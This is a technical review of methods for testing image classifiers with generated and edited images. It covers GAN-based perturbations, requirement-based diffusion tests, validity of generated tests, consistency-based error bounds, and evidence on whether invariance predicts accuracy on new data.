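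A tester could instead change the settings of a simulator, but somebody has to build one for each kind of scene. Dunn and colleagues consider renderers, the programs that draw such scenes, less flexible than generative models. A generative model learns from many photographs how pixels vary together. If cloudy skies in those photographs come with dull light, the model can produce both without anyone writing a rule.

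### Changing a picture from inside the generator

Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on ImageNet. A GAN consists of two networks that train together. The generator turns random numbers and a class name into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real, so its pictures gradually come to look like photographs.

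BigGAN's generator builds a picture in 18 layers. Numbers in the early layers mostly control large features, such as an object's shape and position, while those in the later layers control edges, colours and materials. If someone changes a few numbers in an early layer, the later layers draw the rest of the picture to fit.

The method searches for a change of this kind that makes the classifier fail. To turn a correctly labelled "palace" into a failure with the label "castle", it works as follows:

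1. The generator makes a picture of a palace, called the seed. The tester keeps it only if the classifier labels it "palace".
2. The program adds an adjustable number to every output of the generator's first six layers. These numbers all start at zero, so the picture doesn't change yet.
3. The classifier scores the picture, and the program calculates how far "castle" is from winning.
4. The generator and the classifier are both mathematical functions with known slopes, so the program can work out how each added number affects that distance. It changes them all slightly in the direction that helps "castle".
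5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until "castle" leads by a chosen margin.

The distance in step 3 is

L = (highest score of any label except "castle") − (score of "castle") + c

where c is the margin. Suppose c is 0.2, and the seed scores 0.90 for "palace" and 0.05 for "castle". L is then 0.90 − 0.05 + 0.2 = 1.05. If the scores later reach 0.30 for "palace" and 0.65 for "castle", L is −0.15. The search stops as soon as L falls below zero.

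The edit mustn't turn the palace into a real castle. The formal definition uses a similarity constraint d to mark the safe edits, and here d(p) is true if the Euclidean length of all the added numbers together is below a bound. Dunn and colleagues found that they didn't need to enforce the bound, because the search starts at zero and moves slowly, so the numbers were still small when the label changed. The constraint relies on the assumption that small changes are safe, which only people looking at the pictures can check.

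A small change inside the generator can cause a large change in pixels. In tests made from 1,000 seeds, every edited image differed from its seed by far more than the usual Euclidean bound of 3, so a method limited to that bound could not have produced any of them.

### Eight planted faults

A tester can't easily tell whether a method finds real faults, because nobody has a list of the faults in an ordinary classifier. Dunn and colleagues therefore planted known faults by retraining classifiers on several hundred ImageNet pictures that they chose, and sometimes mislabelled, so that an irrelevant feature predicted the label. In one set, every building under a clear sky was labelled "palace" and every building under a cloudy sky "castle". They then used held-out pictures to check that each classifier had learned its rule.

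The researchers generated 200 tests for each of the eight networks, half in each direction, taking an average of 0.8 minutes per test. The search's only goal was a wrong label, and it had no information about the planted rule. The researchers then compared each seed with its edited version by eye and counted the tests in which the irrelevant feature had visibly changed in the direction expected from the fault.

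| Planted rule | From first label to second | From second label to first |
|---|---|---|
| "Alp" if colours are vivid, "volcano" if dull | 94% | 88% |
| "Palace" if the sky is clear, "castle" if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| "Wolf" if on snow, "husky" if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| "Orange" if there are leaves, "lemon" if not | 69% | 11% |
| "Screen" if switched on, "monitor" if off | 48% | 32% |
| "German shepherd" if the tongue is in, "golden retriever" if out | 25% | 34% |
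| "Coffee mug" if the handle is on the right, "cup" if on the left | 15% | 16% |
| "Screwdriver" if it slopes down, "ballpoint pen" if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |

The fault that depended on colour was the easiest to see, and the two that depended on an object's layout in the frame were the hardest. None of the eight faults involved texture alone.

Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures. The network may have learned a different feature that accompanied the planted one, or the generator may be poor at making the change. The second reason probably explains the results for oranges and lemons, because BigGAN easily removes leaves from around an orange but seldom draws lemons among leaves.

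They argue that any figure clearly above 0% is a success, since pixel perturbations and fixed effects such as artificial fog can't reveal these faults at all. That is a fair way to compare methods, but the figures need a baseline before they can be used as evidence of a fault, because a generator may sometimes cloud the sky even when the network being tested ignores skies. Chance changes could hardly produce the 94% for vivid colours, but they might account for much of the 9% for sloping pens.

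The researchers also knew what to look for. A tester with an unfamiliar classifier would have to compare 200 pairs of pictures and notice a pattern without being told that handles matter.

### A classifier without planted faults

Dunn and colleagues then used the same pairs of classes to test EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network that was among the most accurate at the time. They found at least 200 failing tests for every pair. This number doesn't show how often EfficientNet-B4 fails in use, because the search keeps changing a picture until the label is wrong.

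These failures had no pattern as simple as "cloudy means castle". The researchers think that most features a network uses, such as the largest response of some filter over one region of the picture, have no name in human language. If so, a tester who checks only features that people can name will miss many faults.

They next asked whether their tests had only found the weakness that pixel perturbations already expose. If so, training a network to resist those perturbations should also fix its failures on their tests. They took two versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained, one against changes with a limited Euclidean distance and one against changes with a limit for each pixel, and had both classify tests that had fooled a different network. The table shows how many tests each version labelled correctly.

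| Tests that had fooled | Kind of test | Euclidean version | Per-pixel version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Pixel perturbation | 56% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Generator | 27% | 24% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Pixel perturbation | 36% | 32% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Generator | 25% | 22% |

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the two adversarially trained networks score only 58% and 55%. The pixel perturbations that fooled EfficientNet-B4 therefore hardly affected them, while the generator's tests still did. Part of that gap may arise because the two networks recognise generated pictures less well even before any change, and because some edits will have changed the right label. The gap is also much smaller for tests that had fooled the ordinary ResNet-50, perhaps because the networks share a design. Still, the results support the main claim that adversarial training doesn't remove the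 faults the generator finds.

### Adversarial training against fine and coarse changes

*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, points to a worse problem. The group changed either the first six, the middle six or the last six of BigGAN's layers. Changing the first six has coarse effects on the image, such as giving a building a new shape, and changing the last six has fine effects, such as giving its bricks a new texture.

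They chose a random wrong label as the target for each picture and recorded how large a change it took to make the classifier give that label. The limit on size started at 1, and after every step the program multiplied it by 1.03 and added 0.1. They also scaled the change to each neuron by how much that neuron normally varies, so that one unit meant roughly the same throughout the generator. The table gives the average size needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier.

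| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Euclidean) | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (per pixel) | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 far more robust to fine changes, which needed an average size of 141 or 102 to fool the adversarially trained networks, compared with 7.4 for the ordinary one. But it made ResNet-50 less robust to coarse changes, which needed a size of only 33 or 29, compared with 89 for the ordinary network.

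Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks depend mainly on fine features such as texture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore these, so it relies more on coarse features, including misleading ones such as background colour. This explanation fits the evidence, but the networks also differ in accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76% on ImageNet, about 20 points more than the two adversarially trained versions, and a less accurate network may be easier to fool. Lower accuracy can't fully explain the result, though, because those two versions were the hardest to fool with changes to fine features.

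On handwritten digits, adversarial training did not affect robustness to coarse changes. The researchers think this is because such small, simple pictures can vary much less in coarse ways.

The result also fits a more general finding by Tramèr and Boneh, who had proved for a simple statistical model that robustness to one type of change requires giving up some robustness to another. They also found such trade-offs in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

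The two papers by Dunn's group give different values for the Euclidean bound used to train one of these networks, 0.3 in the 2020 paper and 3 in the 2021 paper, although both report that the network is right on 35% of pictures perturbed up to the bound. The correct figure is 3. A distance of 0.3 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes each colour value by about a fifth of one of its 256 levels. Training against so small a change is very unlikely to have cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76% to 58%.

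### Generating pictures from a written requirement

A search through BigGAN's layers can change anything the generator can draw, but engineers often want pictures to which a particular rule applies. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from rules with a precondition on the picture and a postcondition on the output. One of its rules for ImageNet is that if a picture shows a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, the label must be a kind of bird. Any of 59 ImageNet classes satisfies this rule, so the tester needn't know which bird the picture shows.

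They made the pictures with Flux, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description. A description alone wasn't enough for their driving rules. Flux produced plausible roads but added oncoming cars and changed the camera height, so the pictures didn't match those the network would receive in use.

They therefore labelled the training pictures with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "feathers" or "within 10 metres". For each rule, they selected the pictures that met its precondition and trained a small addition to Flux on them. They generated 1,000 tests at a time with each addition.

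Three ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of 85% to 87% passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests, depending on the classifier and the rule. The rule for insects had the lowest pass rate. When all three classifiers failed on the same picture, the most common answers were "cardoon" and "daisy", both large flowers, and one of the pictures shows a moth on a daisy. A classifier that answers "daisy" has named something in the picture, so Mozumder and colleagues let developers decide whether this is a fault. One classifier made a clearer mistake by calling some insects ticks, which have eight legs.

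Another set of rules comes close to testing invariance to colour and texture. A classifier had to recognise that a person was wearing glasses, whether the person's hair was black, brown or wavy. It failed more than 10% of the tests with brown hair. But each test shows a new face, so a failure doesn't prove that the hair was the cause. When the researchers looked at the failures for black and wavy hair, they suspected that the person's gender was involved.

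### Editing one irrelevant feature at a time

*SeFaR*, a later project by some of the same researchers, gets closer to the cause by editing an existing picture and changing one feature at a time. It requires the following of a network N, for every picture x and every feature k on a list of irrelevant features:

if [pre(x) ⇒ post(N(x))], then [pre(x′) ⇒ post(N(x′))]

Here x′ is the picture after an edit to feature k, pre is the precondition, post is the postcondition, and the arrow means "implies". In the driving rule about a vehicle close ahead in the same lane, pre is the condition on that vehicle's position, and post is the condition that the network doesn't accelerate. Suppose the network holds its speed behind a black car but accelerates when the car is changed to blue. The first bracket is true and the second is false, so the network breaks the requirement. If the network had also accelerated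 behind the black car, the first bracket would be false, and the formula would hold whatever the network did behind the blue one. The requirement therefore separates failures caused by the edit from mistakes the network was already making.

A domain expert arranges the irrelevant features in trees, from general to specific:

- Vehicle in front: type (truck, bus, sedan and others) and colour (black, green, blue and others)
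- Background: natural and man-made
- Weather: dust storm, strong winds, sun glare

The expert can write "and others" to leave a slot open for features that nobody thought of. Testing starts near the top of a tree. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, receives a picture and a written instruction to replace the vehicle in front and leave everything else unchanged. A vision-language model then compares each failing picture with its original and describes what changed. Another program groups descriptions that mean the same thing, such as "blue" and "dark blue". Each later round moves further down the tree and edits only the features that turned up most often in the previous round. In the driving tests, this process added teal, a colour missing from the original tree.

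This removes much of the work of comparing pictures by eye, which Dunn's method left to a person. But it relies on a second network to identify what the failures have in common, and that network's descriptions may be wrong.

For each rule, the researchers started with 100 pictures on which the network behaved correctly and edited each picture ten times for each feature. On average, 16.3% of the resulting tests failed. That average leaves out most combinations of rule and feature with no failures in the first round. For example, changing the background never made the network break four of the seven driving rules. The failure rate across all edits must therefore have been lower.

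The failures were concentrated in a few features. The network accelerated in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead was changed to green, compared with 11.3% when it was changed to blue and 10.5% when it was changed to a truck. Perhaps the network had learned to accelerate at green lights and responded to green elsewhere in the image, though that wouldn't explain the failures with blue vehicles. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than green vehicles in general, so a tester can't predict the effect of two changes by adding their separate effects.

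Changes to the background caused the most failures. One rule forbids the car to steer left when it is in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection. A general change of background made the network break this rule in about 90% of tests. Changing only the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing a traffic-light pole in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%.

None of the networks in these tests is strictly an image classifier. The driving network outputs two numbers, for steering and acceleration, and the tester turns them into a yes or no by checking, for example, whether the acceleration is above zero. The other two networks detect obstacles for a rover and mark big rocks in pictures of Mars. The method would work equally well on a network that outputs a label, but the figure for green vehicles isn't evidence about how often ImageNet classifiers fail.

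### Gradual changes and compound changes

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on realistic changes that a diffusion model introduces gradually. The case for gradual changes comes from earlier work on image damage, which showed that one classifier can be less accurate than another overall and still lose less accuracy as the damage grows. A test that uses only one strength of change can't show this. A developer whose cameras will be used in light snow but never in a blizzard needs to know how well each classifier performs in light snow.

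More recent tests change several things in a picture at once. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes ten edits, which add another object, change how the dragonfly looks or change the setting. A filter removes captions that read unnaturally, an image generator draws the rest, and an object detector discards any picture in which it can't find a dragonfly. The program keeps the picture hardest for ResNet-50 and then edits its caption again, up to three times. After these edits, one caption describes a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup, against a blurred pond and surrounded by tiny planets.

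In one comparison, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one caption edit, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Accuracy fell by no more than 1% on pictures generated from unedited captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly", so the classifiers were not failing just because the pictures were generated.

Much of this loss probably has little to do with colour or texture. Sivakumar and colleagues found that adding another object did the most harm, while changing the object's own appearance or the setting did less. The edit that most often ranked hardest across six classifiers was adding a hot-air balloon, and "balloon" is an ImageNet class. As with the moth on the daisy, a classifier that gives the second object's name has labelled one of two things in the picture, so its answer isn't clearly wrong.

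They also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and two versions trained to cope with changes of style and image damage, but none did significantly better than the ordinary version. This agrees with the 2020 finding that training against pixel perturbations doesn't protect against coarse changes, though it doesn't reproduce the finding that such training does harm.

### How many of the tests are valid

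All these methods assume that the original label is still correct for the edited picture, or that the picture still meets the precondition. When this assumption is false, a classifier output counted as a failure may be correct.

In the 2020 experiments, five people voted on each picture. They first decided whether the seed showed the intended class, and those who accepted it then judged the edited version. Dunn and colleagues report that about 80% of tests kept the seed's label, and that a tester can raise this share by using more computation on each test.

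The figure covers only seeds that the voters had accepted. In a typical experiment, they rejected 53 of 192 seeds, or 28%, even though the classifier had given all of them the intended label. If both rates held for the 2021 tests, about 58% of them (0.72 × 0.80) would show what they were meant to show. The true share was probably higher, since the 2021 tests used familiar classes such as oranges and castles, while the voters judged classes drawn at random from ImageNet.

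*RBT4DNN* reports that 91.9% of generated images met their preconditions across 19 rules, according to classifiers that the researchers trained to check each term. This average can mislead, as one driving rule shows. The rule requires the car to accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. More than a tenth of the tests for this rule failed. The researchers examined 30 of the failures, and all 30 images showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate.

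Mozumder and colleagues report that false alarms stayed below 11.5% for every rule, but they calculate this as a share of all tests. One rule scored 11.3% even though all its failures seem to have been invalid. A developer who has to act on the failures needs to know what share of them are invalid, which for this rule was 30 out of 30. The generator had not learned to judge a distance of 10 metres. After the researchers removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training set, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also invalid.

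The edited pictures in *SeFaR* met their preconditions in 93.4% of cases. Trained classifiers made this judgement for the driving and rover pictures, and a vision-language model made it for Mars. As an illustration, suppose that every picture that broke its precondition also caused a failure:

- 100 − 93.4 = 6.6% of tests would be invalid failures.
- 16.3 − 6.6 = 9.7% of tests would still be valid failures.

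In this worst case, the network would fail on 9.7 of every 93.4 valid pictures, or about 10%, so invalid pictures can't explain the overall result. This calculation uses averages, however, and individual features differ. For one rule, only 71.4% of the pictures with altered tree density seemed to meet the precondition. The researchers looked at some of the rejected pictures and judged that the classifiers had been too strict, which would make the worst case too pessimistic.

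Invalid pictures are more likely than valid ones to cause failures, which makes the worst case more plausible. The problem grows when a program searches for failures. Sivakumar and colleagues asked seven people to check 699 of the generated pictures. In 79 of them, about 16% of those the detector accepted, the detector had found an object that people couldn't see. The full method then picks the picture on which ResNet-50 does worst, and a picture of a pond with no dragonfly is a strong candidate. The share of invalid pictures in the final sets may therefore be higher than 16%. Checking a random sample of all the generated pictures would miss this, so people need to check the pictures that caused the failures.

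### What generators leave out

Testing with generated images can't find failures that occur only on images the generator doesn't produce. GANs tend to drop modes, meaning they fail to produce some kinds of image found in their training data. BigGAN produces relatively few images of lemons among leaves, which may be a mild case of this. Dunn and colleagues also doubt that every change that matters can be made by adjusting a generator's internal values, and they recommend using their method alongside others.

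A generator trained on the same images as the classifier is likely to have the same gaps. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, like the networks it was used to test. If a collection contains only yellow lemons, the classifier may depend on yellow, and the generator may never produce a lemon of another colour that would expose this. The additions to Flux in *RBT4DNN* have a similar limit, because Mozumder and colleagues trained them to match the variety in the network's training pictures. By their measure they succeeded, which makes the tests realistic but also keeps them close to those pictures.

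Image editors trained on a wider range of pictures can add conditions that a dataset lacks. The Mars dataset in *SeFaR* contained no dust storms, and the editor added them. The rock detector then missed the rocks in 2.4% of tests. Because the dataset has no real dust storms for comparison, this result depends on how accurately the editor depicts them.

### Whether unrealistic pictures count

Many generated pictures look slightly wrong, and researchers disagree about whether a failure on such a picture matters. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, argue that tests should resemble the network's training data, since networks aren't expected to be accurate on other data. They used a generative model to estimate how likely each test picture was, given the training data, and called pictures below a threshold invalid. By this standard,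 an average of 42% of the tests from three earlier methods were invalid. Developers would have to sort through these invalid tests to find the failures worth fixing.

Dunn and colleagues, by contrast, think a picture needs only to be recognisable. If a classifier correctly labels an odd-looking palace but switches to "castle" when clouds are added, the switch shows that its label depends on something it shouldn't. The original and edited pictures look about equally artificial, so the artificial look can't easily explain the change.

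The two sides define a valid test differently. Dola and colleagues would consider a picture of a green dog invalid if the training data contained no green dogs. But the requirement that a dog of any colour is still a dog applies to every recognisable dog, however unlikely the picture, so a green dog is a good test of it. Estimating how often a classifier will fail in use, however, requires pictures in roughly the proportions in which they will occur, and none of these generators provides that.

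## What a failed invariance says about reliability

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", then answers "cat" after a tester recolours the animal. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier is unreliable. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The right label is the same for both pictures, so at least one answer is wrong.
2. The label changed with the colour, so the classifier relies on colour.
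3. A classifier that relies on colour will make errors in use.

When a classifier fails an invariance test, logic alone is almost enough to establish that it has made an error. Attributing the error to colour requires a controlled experiment, and predicting errors in use also requires knowing how often colours are misleading in that setting.

### Counting errors without labels

The tester needn't know which animal the photograph shows. "Dog" and "cat" can't both be right, so the pair contains at least one error. With N pairs, the classifier gives 2N answers. If a share d of the pairs disagree, at least dN answers are wrong, so the mean error rate over both versions is at least

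dN / 2N = d/2

In the example of 1,000 shifted images, 12% of the labels changed, so the mean error rate across the original and shifted images must be at least 6%. The true rate was 21%, since accuracy was 80% before the shift and 78% after it.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort pairs into categories that account for the gap. Let w be the share of pairs with two different wrong answers and s the share with the same wrong answer twice. Adding up the errors gives

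mean error rate = d/2 + w/2 + s

For the 1,000 images, this is 6% + 1% + 14% = 21%. The bound falls short mainly because 140 images kept the same wrong label.

Harsh changes cause many new errors, so the bound comes closer to the true error rate. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet photographs that had been rephotographed from a screen or a print. The label changed for 30.7% of the screen pairs, which guarantees a mean error rate of at least 15.3%, and the true rate was 21.8%. For prints, the label changed for 73.4% of pairs, the bound was 36.7%, and the true rate was 42.2%.

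The argument also works for more than two versions. If a classifier labels seven of ten versions of a picture "dog", two "wolf" and one "cat", at most seven of the labels can be right.

The bound applies to the error rate averaged over original and edited pictures, so disagreement alone sets no minimum error rate for the originals. If the labels differ on 12% of pairs, all the guaranteed errors could be on the edited pictures, and the classifier might label every original correctly.

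The argument also assumes that each picture has a single right label. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set, a third of the pictures had more than one valid label. A classifier could output "desk" before an edit and "monitor" after it and be right both times. Some edits also change the right label. If a share v of all pairs disagree for one of these reasons, the bound falls to (d − v)/2. With d = 12% and v = 5%, it is 3.5%. A person can estimate v by checking a random sample of the pairs that disagree.

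### Errors that survive the edit

A model that gives the same answer after every edit in a test can still be wrong, because the edits don't affect some errors. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, work out which errors an edit can expose, using models that read charts. Suppose a model adds 5 to every value. It reads a bar of height 20 as 25 whatever colours and fonts the chart uses, so restyling the chart cannot expose the error.

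Doubling a bar's height from 20 to 40 exposes a model that reads every value 5 too high, because its answer rises from 25 to 45 instead of doubling to 50. A model that reads every value 10% too high passes this test, because its answer doubles from 22 to 44. Adding 10 to the original bar exposes that model, because its answer rises to 33 instead of 32. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that these two edits together catch every error that multiplies the true value by one constant and adds another.

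Edits that change the correct label also miss some errors. If a classifier consistently swaps the labels "dog" and "cat", replacing a dog with a cat changes its answer from "cat" to "dog". A tester without labels sees the expected switch and finds nothing wrong. A test on 150 charts with six labels each flagged 5.3% of the charts when two labels were swapped and 44.0% when all six were moved round in a cycle.

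Agreement between different classifiers doesn't prove that an answer is right either. Wei and colleagues checked whether wrong answers on the original photographs persisted on the second photograph, taken from a screen. A wrong answer persisted 61% of the time when at least three-quarters of the other models had also given it, and 27% of the time when at most a quarter had. Some of the widely shared answers may have been right and the dataset's labels wrong, which would explain the agreement.

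Agreement between a model's answers is better evidence of correctness when its errors are scattered over many labels, because two wrong answers then seldom match. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, found that agreement indicates correctness only above a threshold that depends on this scatter. They also trained chart-reading models towards their own consensus across restyled charts, and accuracy fell in all five runs. Rewarding agreement had made the errors less scattered. Published results on natural images showed the opposite effect, so the harm isn't universal, but a developer who has trained a classifier to be consistent should treat its consistency as weaker evidence of correctness.

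### From a changed label to a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems arise because networks learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label right, such as the grass under a dog. Similarly, a pupil who memorises past exam papers may pass without understanding the subject.

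An edit can expose a shortcut by changing a feature the classifier relies on while the correct label stays the same. If a shortcut caused the classifier's prediction to change, the classifier may also be wrong on thousands of other pictures. But there are at least three other explanations for a changed prediction.

The picture may have been borderline. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a condition that every changed label satisfies. The margin is the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest scores before softmax. An edit can change the label only if

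margin ≤ √2 × (Euclidean length of the change in the scores)

Suppose a classifier scores "dog" at 5.0 and "cat" at 4.8, a margin of 0.2. Recolouring the dog lowers "dog" by 0.15 and raises "cat" by 0.15, which changes the label. The length of this score change is about 0.21, and √2 times that is 0.3, which exceeds the margin. Many harmless edits could move the scores this far, so the new label is weak evidence that colour matters. If the margin had been 5 and recolouring had still changed the label, the scores must have moved a great deal, which would be much better evidence.

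The change in output may also be an artefact of the test. Editing can leave blurred edges or odd lighting, and the classifier may react to those. Burgert and colleagues made a similar objection to the images used to establish the texture-bias finding. The edit may also have changed several features at once, as when a hue shift recolours the grass along with the dog.

A control edit helps with all three. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used one to measure how much vision-language models rely on the surrounding scene when they say whether an object is present. For a photograph of a desk with a keyboard, the method would work like this:

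1. A program erases the keyboard and fills the gap, but leaves the monitor and mouse.
2. The model says whether the picture contains a keyboard. The scene suggests "yes", but the right answer is "no".
3. The model says whether the same edited picture contains an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe.
4. The model's reliance on the scene is its error rate on questions like the one about the keyboard, minus its error rate on questions like the one about the giraffe.

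Editing traces and a general tendency to answer "yes" affect both questions, so they largely cancel out. Mohammad and Younis also tried placebo edits on two models, and these edits shifted the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

A tester can measure how much a classifier relies on a dog's colour by recolouring the dogs and, separately, equally large patches of background. If recolouring the dogs changes 20% of the classifier's labels and recolouring the background changes 8%, only the difference of 12 percentage points is evidence that the dogs' colour matters. The tester also has to recolour the dogs without altering their texture or outline.

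Evidence about one feature may not apply to another. Across 18 models, Mohammad and Younis found no clear relation between how much a model relied on the scene and how much it relied on text pasted into the picture. A developer who finds that a classifier depends on colour still has to test position and texture.

### Existence and frequency

A search that stops only at a failure, like that of Dunn and colleagues, can show that failures exist but not how common they are. Suppose a random edit causes a failure 1% of the time. A program that tries 1,000 independent edits on a picture has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one failure. The share of pictures on which a search finds a failure therefore depends heavily on how long the search runs.

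To estimate how often a classifier fails, the tester chooses pictures and edits at random, without looking at the classifier's answers, and counts the failures. If 30 of 1,000 tests fail, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. If none fail, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, because a classifier with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, supporting a claim of less than one failure per million takes about three million tests without a failure.

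An estimated failure rate applies only to the mix of pictures and edits that the tester sampled. For example, if the tester recolours dogs with hues picked evenly from the colour wheel, the estimate is the failure rate for a set of pictures in which many dogs are green or blue.

One valid failure found by a search is enough to reject the claim that a classifier never changes its label under the permitted edits. It also gives the developer an example to investigate, but it doesn't show that another classifier would be safer. A failure rate estimated from random tests lets the developer compare classifiers, or check one against a tolerated failure rate, but 1,000 random tests will usually miss a fault that affects one picture in 100,000.

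Photographing pictures again is slow, so Wei and colleagues first applied 18 synthetic edits to each picture and averaged the classifier's scores for the right label. They then selected the 20% of pictures with the lowest averages. Under mild conditions, these included 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints. Selecting by the classifier's confidence on the original picture found 58% and 36%. Under the most extreme print conditions, ranking pictures by their average scores was close to chance.

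Selecting pictures that are riskier than average is an efficient way to collect failures. But a developer who reported the failure rate on those pictures as the rate for all pictures would overestimate how often the classifier fails.

### Whether invariance predicts accuracy on new pictures

The best-known evidence on whether invariance matters in use comes from 2020 to 2022, and it seems to conflict. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested 150 ImageNet classifiers on eight collections of pictures, including sketches and artworks. They rotated each picture by 90°, 180° and 270°, or converted it to greyscale, and gave it a score that needs no label:

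- √(p × p′) if the label stayed the same, where p and p′ are the classifier's confidence before and after the edit
- 0 if the label changed

If a classifier answers "dog" with a confidence of 0.9 before an edit and 0.4 after it, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Classifiers with higher average scores on a collection tended to be more accurate on it, with correlations above 0.84 for both kinds of edit (1 would be a perfect linear relation). Across many damaged versions of ImageNet, a single classifier also tended to be more accurate on those where its average score was higher.

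Part of this success comes from the formula's use of the model's confidence. On collections unlike the training data, the share of unchanged labels alone tracked accuracy less well than the full score. The relation can also fail if a developer deliberately builds in invariance. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to be invariant to rotation may not follow their trend. Versions of ResNet-50 trained with strong augmentation departed from the trend on ImageNet-A, a collection of images chosen to be difficult.

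In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made ten edited copies of each input and measured the share that received the most common label. If the edits don't change the correct label, a share of 0.7 means an error rate of at least 0.3 over the copies, because only one label can be correct for all of them. They tested more than 3,000 models, but only 268 classified images, and all the images were small.

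For images, how much the measure explained depended strongly on the edits. It explained 89% of the variation in accuracy on new collections when the edits came from RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation and recolouring, but only 36% with flips and crops and 30% with erased patches. A method based only on confidence explained 63%. A developer who tests the wrong invariance may therefore learn less about accuracy on new collections than from the confidence scores alone.

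Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 204 ImageNet models. They compared each model's accuracy on new pictures with what its accuracy on the standard test set would predict. Suppose one model falls from 80% on that test set to 75% on new pictures, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new pictures, but the first loses much less accuracy.

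To separate the two effects, they fitted a trend through 78 standard models and defined a model's "effective robustness" as its accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy the trend predicts. They then compared effective robustness to artificial changes with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set. The correlation was only 0.24 for damage such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for pixel perturbations designed to cause errors.

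Both results can be true, because Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy and Deng and colleagues didn't. Among the standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. If accurate classifiers also tend to be more invariant, invariance will track accuracy on new pictures even when it adds nothing to what ordinary accuracy already predicts. The two groups also edited different pictures. Deng's group edited pictures from the new collection itself, while Taori's group edited ImageNet pictures and used the results to predict accuracy on a different collection.

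Neither study changed the object's position, colour or texture alone, so neither directly tests what failing on a recoloured dog implies about reliability. On texture, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that a preference for shape didn't explain how well ImageNet models do on new kinds of picture. The only regular pattern was that models with a stronger preference for shape were less accurate on ordinary pictures.

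### Evidence from newer models

Newer studies are more favourable to artificial tests, at least when the tests resemble the conditions of use. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found that, for networks that outline objects in street scenes, performance on artificially damaged pictures correlated very strongly with performance on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. But the study compares raw performance, so the correlation may only reflect that better networks did better on both.

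*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common image edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. The models were generally not robust, and robustness scores could predict how the edits affected accuracy in later tasks. This is a narrower claim than saying the scores predict accuracy on a new collection of images, because here the edits themselves cause the errors.

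In a stricter comparison, Wei and colleagues first predicted the accuracy of each of their 44 classifiers on mildly altered photographs from its ordinary accuracy alone. The predictions were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points for photographed screens and 6.6 for photographed prints. Adding accuracy and confidence on synthetic edits as predictors reduced these errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points. The synthetic edits probably helped because photographing a screen or print adds similar blur and noise.

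Consistency itself was less useful. The team started from a larger set of measures and added the share of changed labels and two measures of how confidence changed from picture to picture. The prediction error fell from 3.4 to 2.3 points for prints but rose from 2.9 to 3.0 for screens.

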